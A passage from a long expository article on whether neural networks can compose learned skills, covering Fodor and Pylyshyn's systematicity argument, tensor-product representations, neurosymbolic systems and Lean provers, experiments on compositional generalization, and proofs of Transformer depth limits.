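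Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing native speakers with someone who learns a language from a phrase book. A traveler could memorize the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can say the other. Similarly, people who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store." An earlier argument for symbols assumed that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, which connectionists could deny. This argument doesn't need that assumption because it can be made with a pair of short sentences.

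The second premise relies on grammar. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, the rule that permits one sentence also permits the other. The words must also mean the same thing in both sentences, which is why idioms are exceptions. Knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand "kick the bucket".

The networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind might have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". Nothing connects the two units, so a network could easily have one without the other. A designer could always include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this doesn't explain why nature produces only systematic minds.

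The third premise includes an "unless" because a network can run a symbol system, much as transistors run a word processor. The symbols would then explain the thinking, with the network serving as the hardware. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a dilemma for connectionists, in which their networks either fail to match human thought or add nothing new to the theory of it.

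### Guarantees and reliable behavior

Symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin et al., 2026) recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. He imagined a machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reverse sentences. The machine makes every sentence from parts with fixed meanings, yet it can't represent Mary loving John. A defender of symbols has to add an assumption about the program to exclude such machines, just as a connectionist has to add one about the network.

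The philosopher David Chalmers found a different flaw, which Russin and colleagues also describe. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks depends on features that all networks share, including those that implement a symbol system. If the argument worked, it would show that even those networks can't be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that they can.

Eponon and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new architecture. They borrow Aizawa's comparison with astronomy. Ptolemy could explain why Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun only by adding a rule that tied their motion to the Sun's. In Copernicus's model, this follows from the layout of the orbits. Eponon and colleagues see chain-of-thought prompting and training on human feedback as similar added rules. The architecture they propose, which separates reasoning, identity and memory, is still only a concept.

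This is a reasonable standard for a theory of why all human minds are systematic, but it is too strict for judging whether a particular system is capable. No one is born able to read, but literate adults read new sentences almost without fail. Eponon and colleagues also cite neural models' persistent difficulty with Chollet's ARC puzzles, but by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 on the original version.

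If reliable behavior is enough, we need a way to test for it, and the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed one. He used a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorized all 100 sentences. Both would pass a test on those sentences. To tell them apart, we could introduce an eleventh name in one sentence and see whether each speaker understands it with the other nine predicates. The next section covers similar tests that researchers now run on neural networks.

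### How systematic people are

The first premise may also exaggerate how systematic human thought is. *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* (O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, 2014) argues that human thought depends heavily on context. Its best-known example is the Wason selection task. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people fail to choose the 7 when asked which cards could break the rule. They do much better at deciding whom to check when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 21, although the logic is the same.

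Defenders of symbols usually reply that people have the underlying competence, but that limits on attention or memory sometimes keep them from using it. O'Reilly and colleagues answer that commercial symbolic programs have few such limits and still handle common sense badly. Sensitivity to context seems to be part of what makes people intelligent.

They don't dismiss systematicity, though. People can learn algebra and logic, and can tell that a nonsense sentence like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical. The neural networks of the 1980s didn't explain these abilities well. A network meant to match human generality therefore has to be fairly systematic, but not perfectly so.

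### Structure inside vectors

Networks can also represent structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had tried many times to do this, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. In the same year, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published the most influential method, which represents each participant and each role as a vector, multiplies each participant's vector by the vector for its role, and adds up the results.

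Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each entry of a participant by each entry of a role gives a grid of four numbers. "John loves Mary" is the grid for John as lover plus the grid for Mary as loved one:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary as loved one | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
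| "John loves Mary" (sum) | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |

"Mary loves John" gives a different grid, with 2.6 and 1.8 above 2.2 and −0.4. To find out who loves whom, the network multiplies each row by a role vector and adds up the products. For the lover in "John loves Mary", this gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is John. The same procedure works for any participant in either role, although no single number in the grid stands for John. (The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length one.)

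Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that such a grid doesn't literally contain John the way a sentence contains the word "John", so John can't affect what the system does next. But a later layer can extract John from the grid and use the result, so John seems to do most of what a part needs to do.

Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) develop this into a general theory in *Neurocompositional computing*, arguing that intelligence needs both continuity and compositionality. Continuity means that similar things have similar vectors, so what a network learns about "lock" carries over to "fasten". Compositionality lets a system that knows "lock" and "-able" understand "lockable". Older symbolic programs could understand "lockable" but couldn't generalize from "lock" to "fasten", and older networks had the opposite problem.

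They argue that joining a symbolic machine to a separate neural one wouldn't solve this, because the same piece of knowledge often needs both properties. For example, "lock" has to be near "fasten" and also be available as a part of "lockable".

Smolensky and colleagues classify Transformers as a first generation of compositional neural systems. The links that attention makes between words partly match grammatical relations, but the pattern disappears once a layer has used it. Second-generation systems store structure explicitly in vectors that the rest of the network can read. However, the leading language models have improved greatly since 2022 while remaining mostly Transformers. Explicit structure may still help, but it is evidently unnecessary for much of what people once thought required it.

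### Joining networks to symbols

Neurosymbolic AI applies the view that neural networks need help with composition by combining them with explicit symbolic machinery, such as logical rules, search procedures or computer programs. Gary Marcus, its best-known advocate, argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that neural networks learn well but generalize poorly, while symbolic systems generalize well but learn poorly. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who answered a survey thought that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

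The article also gives some evidence that symbols can reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, used a neural network to recognize objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. Mao's system needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92 percent with a hundredth as many. In Chollet's terms, some of this efficiency comes from priors, because a person supplied the symbolic method of reasoning.

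Symbols work less well where rules have many exceptions. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, has collected more than 25 million commonsense statements, including that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. Its software can conclude that seeing your child would make you smile, which is often but not always true.

Connecting a neural network to a symbolic program is also difficult. When Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's language, the translation looked right at first but made the date the thing touching the object. GPT-3 is an old model, but there is still a danger that a symbolic program will reason correctly from a mistranslation.

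Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how networks learn. Symbolic steps pose the same problem for gradient descent as hard routing, but reinforcement learning can get around it if the symbolic part supplies the reward.

### A model that proposes and a checker that decides

Mathematical proof is the clearest example of a working hybrid. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs, and it includes a program that checks every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a system might proceed as follows.

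1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean: for all whole numbers m and n, if both are even, then m + n is even.
2. The model proposes a proof. It writes m as 2a and n as 2b, then claims that m + n = 2ab.
3. Lean can't derive 2ab from 2a + 2b, so it rejects the proof and returns an error message for that step.
4. The harness passes the message to the model, which changes the step to m + n = 2(a + b).
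5. Lean checks the new version and accepts it.

For harder theorems, *LEAP* (2026) describes an agent that first sketches the proof and divides the work into smaller theorems, called lemmas. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, any later proof can rely on it, so the agent can prove the theorem one part at a time.

Such systems have become very strong. The 2025 Putnam competition for university students had 12 problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of them in Lean, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. A general language model without such an agent can do very poorly on formal proofs. In *LEAP*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 128 attempts at each of 60 olympiad-style problems, and it solved six of the 30 basic problems and one of the 30 advanced ones. The two tests used different problems, so the gap doesn't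 measure how much the surrounding system contributes.

Formal proofs may also be harder to write than informal ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level working in ordinary language. A model can therefore do excellent mathematics without a symbolic checker, but people then have to check its proofs.

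Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the problem someone meant to solve. For the 2026 olympiad, *Magenta* (2026) added a final judge that compares the Lean proof with the original problem and the informal solution, and rejects it if part of the argument is missing. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) warns that a file can compile with unfinished work, because Lean allows the word "sorry" to stand in for a missing proof.

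Lean also can't ensure that the model finds a proof. A system could prove a theorem and fail on a close variant, and Lean would only keep the failure from being counted as a success. This makes accepted proofs trustworthy, but it doesn't guarantee what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, that anyone with one ability would also have its variants.

### Programs written by a network

The same issue arises more widely with ordinary code. When a model writes a program in a language such as Python to count a shop's late orders, the interpreter that runs the program does the counting.

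Marcus considers this a vindication. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he argues that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. He says the same of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because its leaked source code includes a 3,167-line file made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He thinks Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

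He offers no experiment that separates the two explanations. A fair test would run weaker and stronger models in the same harness, and run one model in several harnesses. His definition is also very broad. Almost all software contains if-then rules, so nearly any product that uses a language model would count as neurosymbolic. Few people who favor neural networks would deny that such products need ordinary software.

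The opposite interpretation is based on the network's role in writing the program. Python is very much the kind of symbol system that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, with strict grammar and reusable parts. The interpreter runs the program, but the network has to write it and put each variable in the right place. Confusing a − b with b − a is the programming equivalent of confusing who loves whom. A network that reliably writes correct new programs has much of the ability that, according to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, its design could not explain, and it learned this ability from examples.

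Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that such a network has learned to implement a symbol system. This answer would save their theory of the mind but weaken the case for building symbols in by hand, since ordinary training could then produce them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory always allowed for some outside help. They noted that people often handle language better with pencil and paper, and took this to mean that people had been limited by memory rather than knowledge. They also thought that a network couldn't gain memory without new units and connections, which would change how it computes. A language model can partly avoid this problem by writing out a chain of thought. An interpreter does more than paper because it also applies the rules.

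When a model runs code to solve a problem, that is good evidence that exact symbolic machinery is useful. Its ability to write the code is also evidence that networks can handle symbolic structure, though Marcus could reply that most programs a model writes resemble ones it has seen. To answer him, researchers have to control a network's training data and test the network on combinations left out of that data.

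## Whether trained networks recombine what they have learned

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A network has to turn short commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The networks of the time did well on commands like those in their training but failed badly on new combinations of the same words, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. Transformers had similar trouble on COGS, a 2020 test in which a network has to turn English sentences into logical form. They got 96 to 99 percent of familiar sentence types right but only 16 to 35 percent of new ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026). In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented grammars, so that it had to work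 out new words and rules from a few examples each time. On grammars it had never seen, it matched people's accuracy and made similar errors. An ordinary network can therefore be about as systematic as people if researchers train it specifically for that. It is harder to find out whether more usual training has the same effect.

### The compositionality gap

A language model may correctly answer that Taq-i Kisra, an ancient ruin, is in Iraq and that Iraq's capital is Baghdad, yet give the wrong answer when asked for the capital of the country where Taq-i Kisra stands. The compositionality gap is the share of such failures among the cases where the model answers each separate question correctly. For example, if a model answers both separate questions correctly for 80 landmarks but the combined question for only 48 of those, the gap is 32 / 80, or 40 percent. The measure excludes cases where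 the model gets a separate question wrong, so missing facts can't widen the gap.

Researchers first reported the gap in 2022, in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for it in newer models. Their 18 two-step tasks included translating the opposite of a word into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and naming the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. They compared many models on four of the tasks, with 100 questions each.

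| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap by less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models did better, as one would expect if writing down the first answer makes the second step easier. But OpenAI has not published how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

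Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined the models with the logit lens, a technique that finds the words closest to the network's internal state at each layer. When a small Llama model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the same model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name hardly ever appeared. Models could answer correctly either way, so a correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model took two steps. The route was only weakly related to accuracy. The direct route, with no sign of the intermediate answer, was more common on tasks where roughly the same shift in the network's vector space led from every question to its answer.

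### New sequences that compute old functions

The same problem affects tests on unseen combinations, because a model might get one right without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues designed their experiments to detect this. Two of their six functions, filter (keep only the vowels) and mode (return the most frequent letter), appeared near the beginning of this article. The others are:

- sort, which puts the letters in alphabetical order
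- shift, which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet
- concatenate, which joins two strings
- union, which lists each distinct letter of two strings once

They trained small Transformers from scratch on four fifths of the possible sequences of a given length (two to six functions) and tested them on the rest. Direct models learned only from final answers. Step-by-step models also learned from the result after each function, and wrote out these intermediate results when tested.

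The direct models did well on many unseen sequences, especially those of four to six functions. Pruthi and colleagues then replaced the six functions with random substitution tables, which swap each letter for another. With these tables, different sequences almost always give different results. The direct models learned the training sequences and could apply them to new strings, but got every unseen sequence wrong, even those with only two functions. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on both sets of functions.

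The direct models succeeded on the first set because different sequences can amount to the same function, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. Suppose training includes "filter, then mode, then sort" and the test includes "filter, then sort, then mode". Both return the most frequent vowel, so a model that has learned to find it in one step can pass the test without chaining three functions. Some sequences are equivalent only for some strings. "Mode, then filter" also returns the most frequent vowel of "banana", because the word's most frequent letter is a vowel, but it fails for "tattoo", where the most frequent letter is "t".

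To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues ran all 720 orderings of the six functions on 1,000 random strings. They linked any two orderings that produced the same output for at least 1 percent of the strings, which sorted the orderings into 14 groups. Then they varied how many of the test orderings came from groups also represented in the training data.

| Test orderings with an equivalent in training | Direct model's accuracy |
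|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The test result depends heavily on the threshold for calling two orderings equivalent. When orderings counted as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95 percent of strings, a direct model scored 84 percent on a test that supposedly shared nothing with its training. A researcher who removed only near-exact duplicates would have concluded that the model composes very well.

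The 1 percent threshold also has a drawback. Orderings in the same group often end with the same functions, so holding out a whole group may remove certain endings from the training data. This can't explain the results with the substitution tables, because Pruthi and colleagues split those sequences at random and accuracy was still zero.

A direct model needs some skill to use an equivalence, because it has to place an unseen ordering in the right group. But when Pruthi and colleagues added an idle step to the substitution tables, which created groups of exactly equivalent sequences, the models needed four or five members of a group in training before they could handle the others. This skill also doesn't help with a function that is new as a whole, which is the case that matters for unfamiliar tasks.

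A larger model showed the same pattern on real code. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B to predict the outputs of short programs from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They set aside nine problems with six programs each. Programs for the same problem compute the same function in different ways, as a loop and a recursive program might both compute Fibonacci numbers. When the fine-tuning data included four of a problem's six programs, the model usually became much better at the other two, but it barely improved when the data included none. Replacing the programs' names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just recalling answers by name.

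Real programs also differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence explains the whole improvement. Still, a high score on unseen programs is weak evidence of composition if the model was trained on other programs that do the same thing.

### How widely each component appears in training

Step-by-step models did very well on unseen sequences of the length they had trained on, but much worse when the length changed a lot. Pruthi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to module coverage, the extent to which each function appears in the same positions and next to the same neighbors in training as in the test.

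They measure the difference at a given position with the formula

D = Σ_f p_test(f) · ln[p_test(f) / p_train(f)],

where p_train(f) and p_test(f) are the shares of training and test sequences that have function f in that position. Suppose only filter and sort can come first. If filter comes first in half the sequences in both training and test, D is zero. If it comes first in 90 percent of training sequences but only 10 percent of test sequences, D is 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 1.76.

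Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the average of D over all positions rose. The models had partly learned what each function does in its usual position, rather than what it does in any position.

Equivalences made this worse. Step-by-step models sometimes wrote incorrect intermediate results for the string functions but still gave the correct final answer, so they had evidently used a shortcut instead of following their own steps. The substitution tables offer no shortcuts, and there the final answers were correct exactly as often as the full sequence of steps.

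### Skills shown only in the prompt

In the experiments so far, models learned their skills in training. A more flexible system could also combine skills it had just seen demonstrated. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 open models with nine two-part tasks. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A number sign after two words means "swap them". For "* Rich Humble #", the model has to do both and answer "Proud Poor".

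Each prompt contained examples of the two simple skills, and most also contained a few examples of the combined task. The models did better, as expected, when given more examples of the combined task, but worse when given more examples of the simple skills. When the number of examples for each simple skill rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of one Llama model with 13 billion parameters fell by 7.5 percent.

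In their wrong answers, the models often carried out only one of the two operations, and the more examples of an operation they had seen, the more likely they were to carry out that one alone. This suggests that they imitated examples with similar symbols without identifying that the question required both skills. Showing intermediate steps in the combined examples didn't reliably help, because the models could still match a skill to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote each simple example as a combined one with a step marked as missing. Most of the 12 models are now old, so stronger ones may well combine the skills without this help.

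### Training on more combinations

Other researchers have found that ordinary networks do generalize to new combinations if they train on enough different ones. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that lack the attention step of a Transformer. Each task combines a few matrices, called modules, from a fixed collection:

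f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ_k z_k Θ_k x).

Here x is a list of numbers, Θ_k is a module, z_k is its weight, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω turns the result into an output. The network receives x and a description of the modules to use and their weights, and must predict f(x). With 16 modules and three per task, there are 560 possible sets of modules.

On tasks held out from training, sufficiently large networks reached an R² of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction, whether the task was described by a list, a sentence or a set of solved examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network could in principle solve the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 roughly doubles that number, while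 the number of possible sets of three modules rises from 560 to 4,960. A network that finds the general solution needs far less capacity than one that memorizes every task, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

The choice of training tasks mattered as much as their number. Each module had to appear in some of them, and no group of modules could appear only with one another. If modules 1 to 8 never appear in the same task as modules 9 to 16, the training data don't determine how module 3 combines with module 12. Rare modules also lowered performance, but a few very common ones did no harm. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found something similar for images: a greater variety of combinations helps, but more data alone does not. Larger networks don't always help either. *COGITAO* (2025), named after its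 set of visual reasoning tasks, reports no noticeable gain on unseen combinations when models grew from 1 to 25 million parameters.

Equivalence can't explain the success of Redhardt and colleagues' networks, because they defined their tasks so that different combinations always compute different functions. But their modules are added together, and none depends on another's result. This is closer to blending than to a chain of operations, so the networks' success doesn't contradict the failure of Pruthi and colleagues' direct models.

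The networks that generalized also represented the parts of a task internally. Redhardt and colleagues used a simple linear formula to identify which modules a task used from a network's hidden layers, and this worked best in the networks that handled new combinations best. They found a similar relationship in four image generators asked to draw things like a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. An and Du measured how well the internal vector for a phrase like "jump twice" could be predicted from those for "jump" and "twice". In small Transformers trained with varying numbers of meaningless extra words, this measure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training the networks to make the phrase vectors more predictable improved their accuracy. These results fit Smolensky's idea that vectors can carry structure, and suggest that networks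 can learn such structure without a designer building it in.

### Learning to compose by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain skills that it previously used only one at a time. In a two-stage experiment reported in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 25 string functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16", which removes repeated neighboring letters.

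1. The model learned each function separately. It saw the definitions while producing worked solutions, then trained on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant.
2. The researchers divided the functions into two groups and gave the model problems from one group, such as func_2(func_16(x)). It reasoned in text and received a reward only if its final answer was correct.

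They then tested the model on chains of up to six functions from the other group. When the second stage had covered only single functions, the model got about 90 percent of single-function problems right, less than 25 percent of pairs, and almost none of the longer chains. When the second stage had covered pairs, accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 percent on chains of three and from 1 to 15 percent on chains of four, even though the model had not been trained on chains that long or on any chains of those functions.

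This is progress, but still far from reliable. If a model got each function right 90 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve 0.9³, or 73 percent, of three-function problems. But later steps are probably harder than applying a single function to an ordinary string, because earlier functions can make the string longer or stranger. Of the remaining errors, 55 percent were mistakes in applying one function, whereas before this training the model often ignored the chain or misread how its parts were connected.

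The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills but had practiced composition only on strings solved 35 percent of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

Imitation worked much worse than trial and error. Training the model on correct solutions to the same pairs improved its accuracy on chains of three by less than 1 percent. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found a similar difference in a Transformer whose entire training data they knew. Imitation helped at first and then leveled off, while reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. This is evidence that reinforcement learning does more than increase how often a model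 gives answers it could already produce.

Several studies found that practicing skills separately is not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each one but almost always failed on problems that required two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped less with combined tasks.

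A result in *Select and Improve* (2026) seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' success. The paper used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. The models improved a lot if their earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, but not at all if it had covered only single problems. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model started with pairs and already got some of them right. A model that has never practiced chaining may almost never earn a reward if it starts with chains of three to five.

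A problem's structure, as well as its length, affects whether a model can solve it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than in training and arrangements of operations they had not seen. But the models remained weak at expressions with most of the calculation on the right, such as 8 − (6 / (5 − 2)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right must commit to the 8 before working out the rest.

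### Running the same layers again

All these gains from reinforcement learning depend on a model writing out its reasoning. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a network can combine facts without writing anything down. Suppose the question is who was married to the performer of "Imagine". An ordinary Transformer retrieves John Lennon in its early layers and then has to retrieve Yoko Ono in later ones. If it has stored the fact about Lennon's marriage only in the early layers, the later layers can't retrieve it.

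A recurrent-depth transformer avoids this by running the same layers several times, each pass starting from the output of the one before. A fact stored in any of those layers is available again on the next pass.

Kohli and colleagues trained networks on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and on 273,600 two-step conclusions. They left 5 percent of the facts out of all the two-step examples, so the networks learned these facts only individually. They then tested the networks on nearly 2,000 questions that required combining two of these held-out facts. Ordinary Transformers with four or eight layers never scored above zero. A network that ran four layers twice learned to answer the questions, and one that ran them four times learned much faster.

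The networks learned to combine facts long after they had memorized their training data. They first learned to answer new questions about facts they had already practiced combining, and only later learned to answer questions about facts they had never combined. A researcher who stopped training once the networks had memorized the examples would have concluded that they could not combine facts.

Extra passes also allowed longer chains. In a second experiment, with chains of up to 12 facts in training, a network trained with eight passes could follow chains of 19 facts when allowed more passes during the test. One trained with six reached 14. Beyond a certain number, further passes made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. (The next section covers proofs about how many steps a network can carry out without such help.)

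### What the successful cases share

How the models handle the intermediate result explains much of the conflict between these studies. The direct models and the ordinary Transformers had to pass it from one layer to the next without writing it down, and they failed on combinations that formed new functions or used facts never combined before. Models that could write it down, or run the same layers on it again, often succeeded. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons could do neither, but their modules are added together, so there was no intermediate result to pass on.

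Much of the rest depends on the training data. Networks generalized when each component had appeared alongside a variety of others and when at least some of the training required them to combine components. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network was trained this way. These results mostly support the idea that D skills used over T steps make D^T tasks possible, because a model doesn't need training on most of those tasks. But it does need training on combining skills, and its accuracy still falls as chains get longer.

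Almost all of these experiments also told the model which functions to apply and in which order, or which relations to follow. A person facing an unfamiliar problem usually has to find the sequence of steps first. Countdown tests this on a small scale, since the player has to choose the operations but works with only a few numbers and four kinds of arithmetic.

### The missing experiment on frontier models

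None of these studies shows whether the strongest current models succeed on combinations that are new to them. As Pruthi and colleagues point out, outsiders don't know most of what is in a large model's training data, so they can't tell whether a test combination was already there. Even with access to the data, they could find a copied test question with a text search, but would probably miss a program that computes the same function in a completely different way.

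Inventing the components, as Yuan and colleagues did, solves part of this problem. The name "func_16" is new to every model, but the training data of a model trained on large amounts of code probably includes many functions that remove repeated letters under other names, and certainly includes functions inside functions. Random substitution tables would be less familiar. A frontier model that wrote out each step would probably apply them without much trouble. That would show that it can follow a given sequence, but wouldn't test whether it can find one.

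A developer could run a more informative experiment by training two copies of a model, one on all the data and one without any examples that combine two chosen skills. Both copies would be tested on problems that require using the two skills together, with prompts that don't mention this. If the second copy did nearly as well as the first, it would have composed the skills itself. The main obstacles are that training a large model twice is expensive and that finding every example to remove is difficult.

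## What mathematics says about composing many steps

When a trained network fails to chain two facts, the cause may be its training or its design. A proof can sometimes show that the cause is the design, because no setting of the weights would let a network of that size and depth do the task.

### Two lookups in one layer

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the jobs of n mothers, and asks what John's mother does for a living. There are n possible jobs. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably if

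H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

H is the number of attention heads, which process the prompt in parallel. Each head returns d numbers of p bits each. The left side is roughly how much information about the jobs can reach the token where the model produces its answer, and the right side is how much information it takes to write down the whole list of jobs.

The proof replaces the layer with three people.

1. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows every mother's job, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other.
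2. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen.
3. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the one who matters, so her message has to cover every mother.
4. With four mothers and four jobs, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible lists, which take 8 bits to tell apart. If Faye can send only 7 bits, she has 128 different messages, so at least two lists share a message. Those lists differ for at least one mother, and if she happens to be John's, Xavier can't know which job is right. For n mothers, Faye needs n log₂ n bits.
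5. An attention head returns a weighted average over the tokens in the prompt. The job tokens affect that average only through one sum of d numbers and one total weight, or (d + 1)p bits per head. If a layer with fewer than n log₂ n bits in all its heads could answer every question, Faye could copy its method and send a message that is too short to work.

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The theorem therefore applies once the prompt lists more than about 5,300 mothers. With 8,192 mothers, the list of jobs takes 8,192 × 13 = 106,496 bits, which is 40,448 more than the left side. Averaged over all lists and questions, the error rate is at least this difference divided by 3n log₂ n, or about 13 percent. This lower bound never exceeds a third, however long the list.

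Real layers probably fail much earlier. Peng and colleagues point out that the proof lets Faye encode her list as efficiently as possible, while a weighted average encodes it very poorly. But the proof also assumes that the jobs are random. If nearly every mother is a doctor, Faye needs far fewer bits.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only one layer, while current models have dozens. A second layer makes the task much easier, because the model can identify Helen at John's token in the first layer and retrieve her job in the next.

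### More functions and more layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They studied decoder-only Transformers, the type behind current language models, in which a token can look only at earlier tokens. Such a network with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. The hard prompts list the functions in reverse order. The tokens that describe the last function come first, so they can't see the value to which the network will have to apply it.

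A small network with one more layer can do the task, and so can a single layer that writes down L intermediate results. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, which is rare in this field, and it shows that extra width is sometimes a very poor substitute for extra depth.

However, the inequality has no bearing on practical prompts. In the example above, Hdp is 32 × 128 × 16 = 2¹⁶. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so the prompt would need at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with 1,234 digits, for the inequality to matter. The theorem describes how requirements grow with prompt length, but it doesn't establish what a two-layer network can do with a prompt of realistic length.

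### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A network with 60 layers does 60 rounds of computation to produce each token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Each round performs many operations in parallel, but the number of rounds doesn't grow with the problem.

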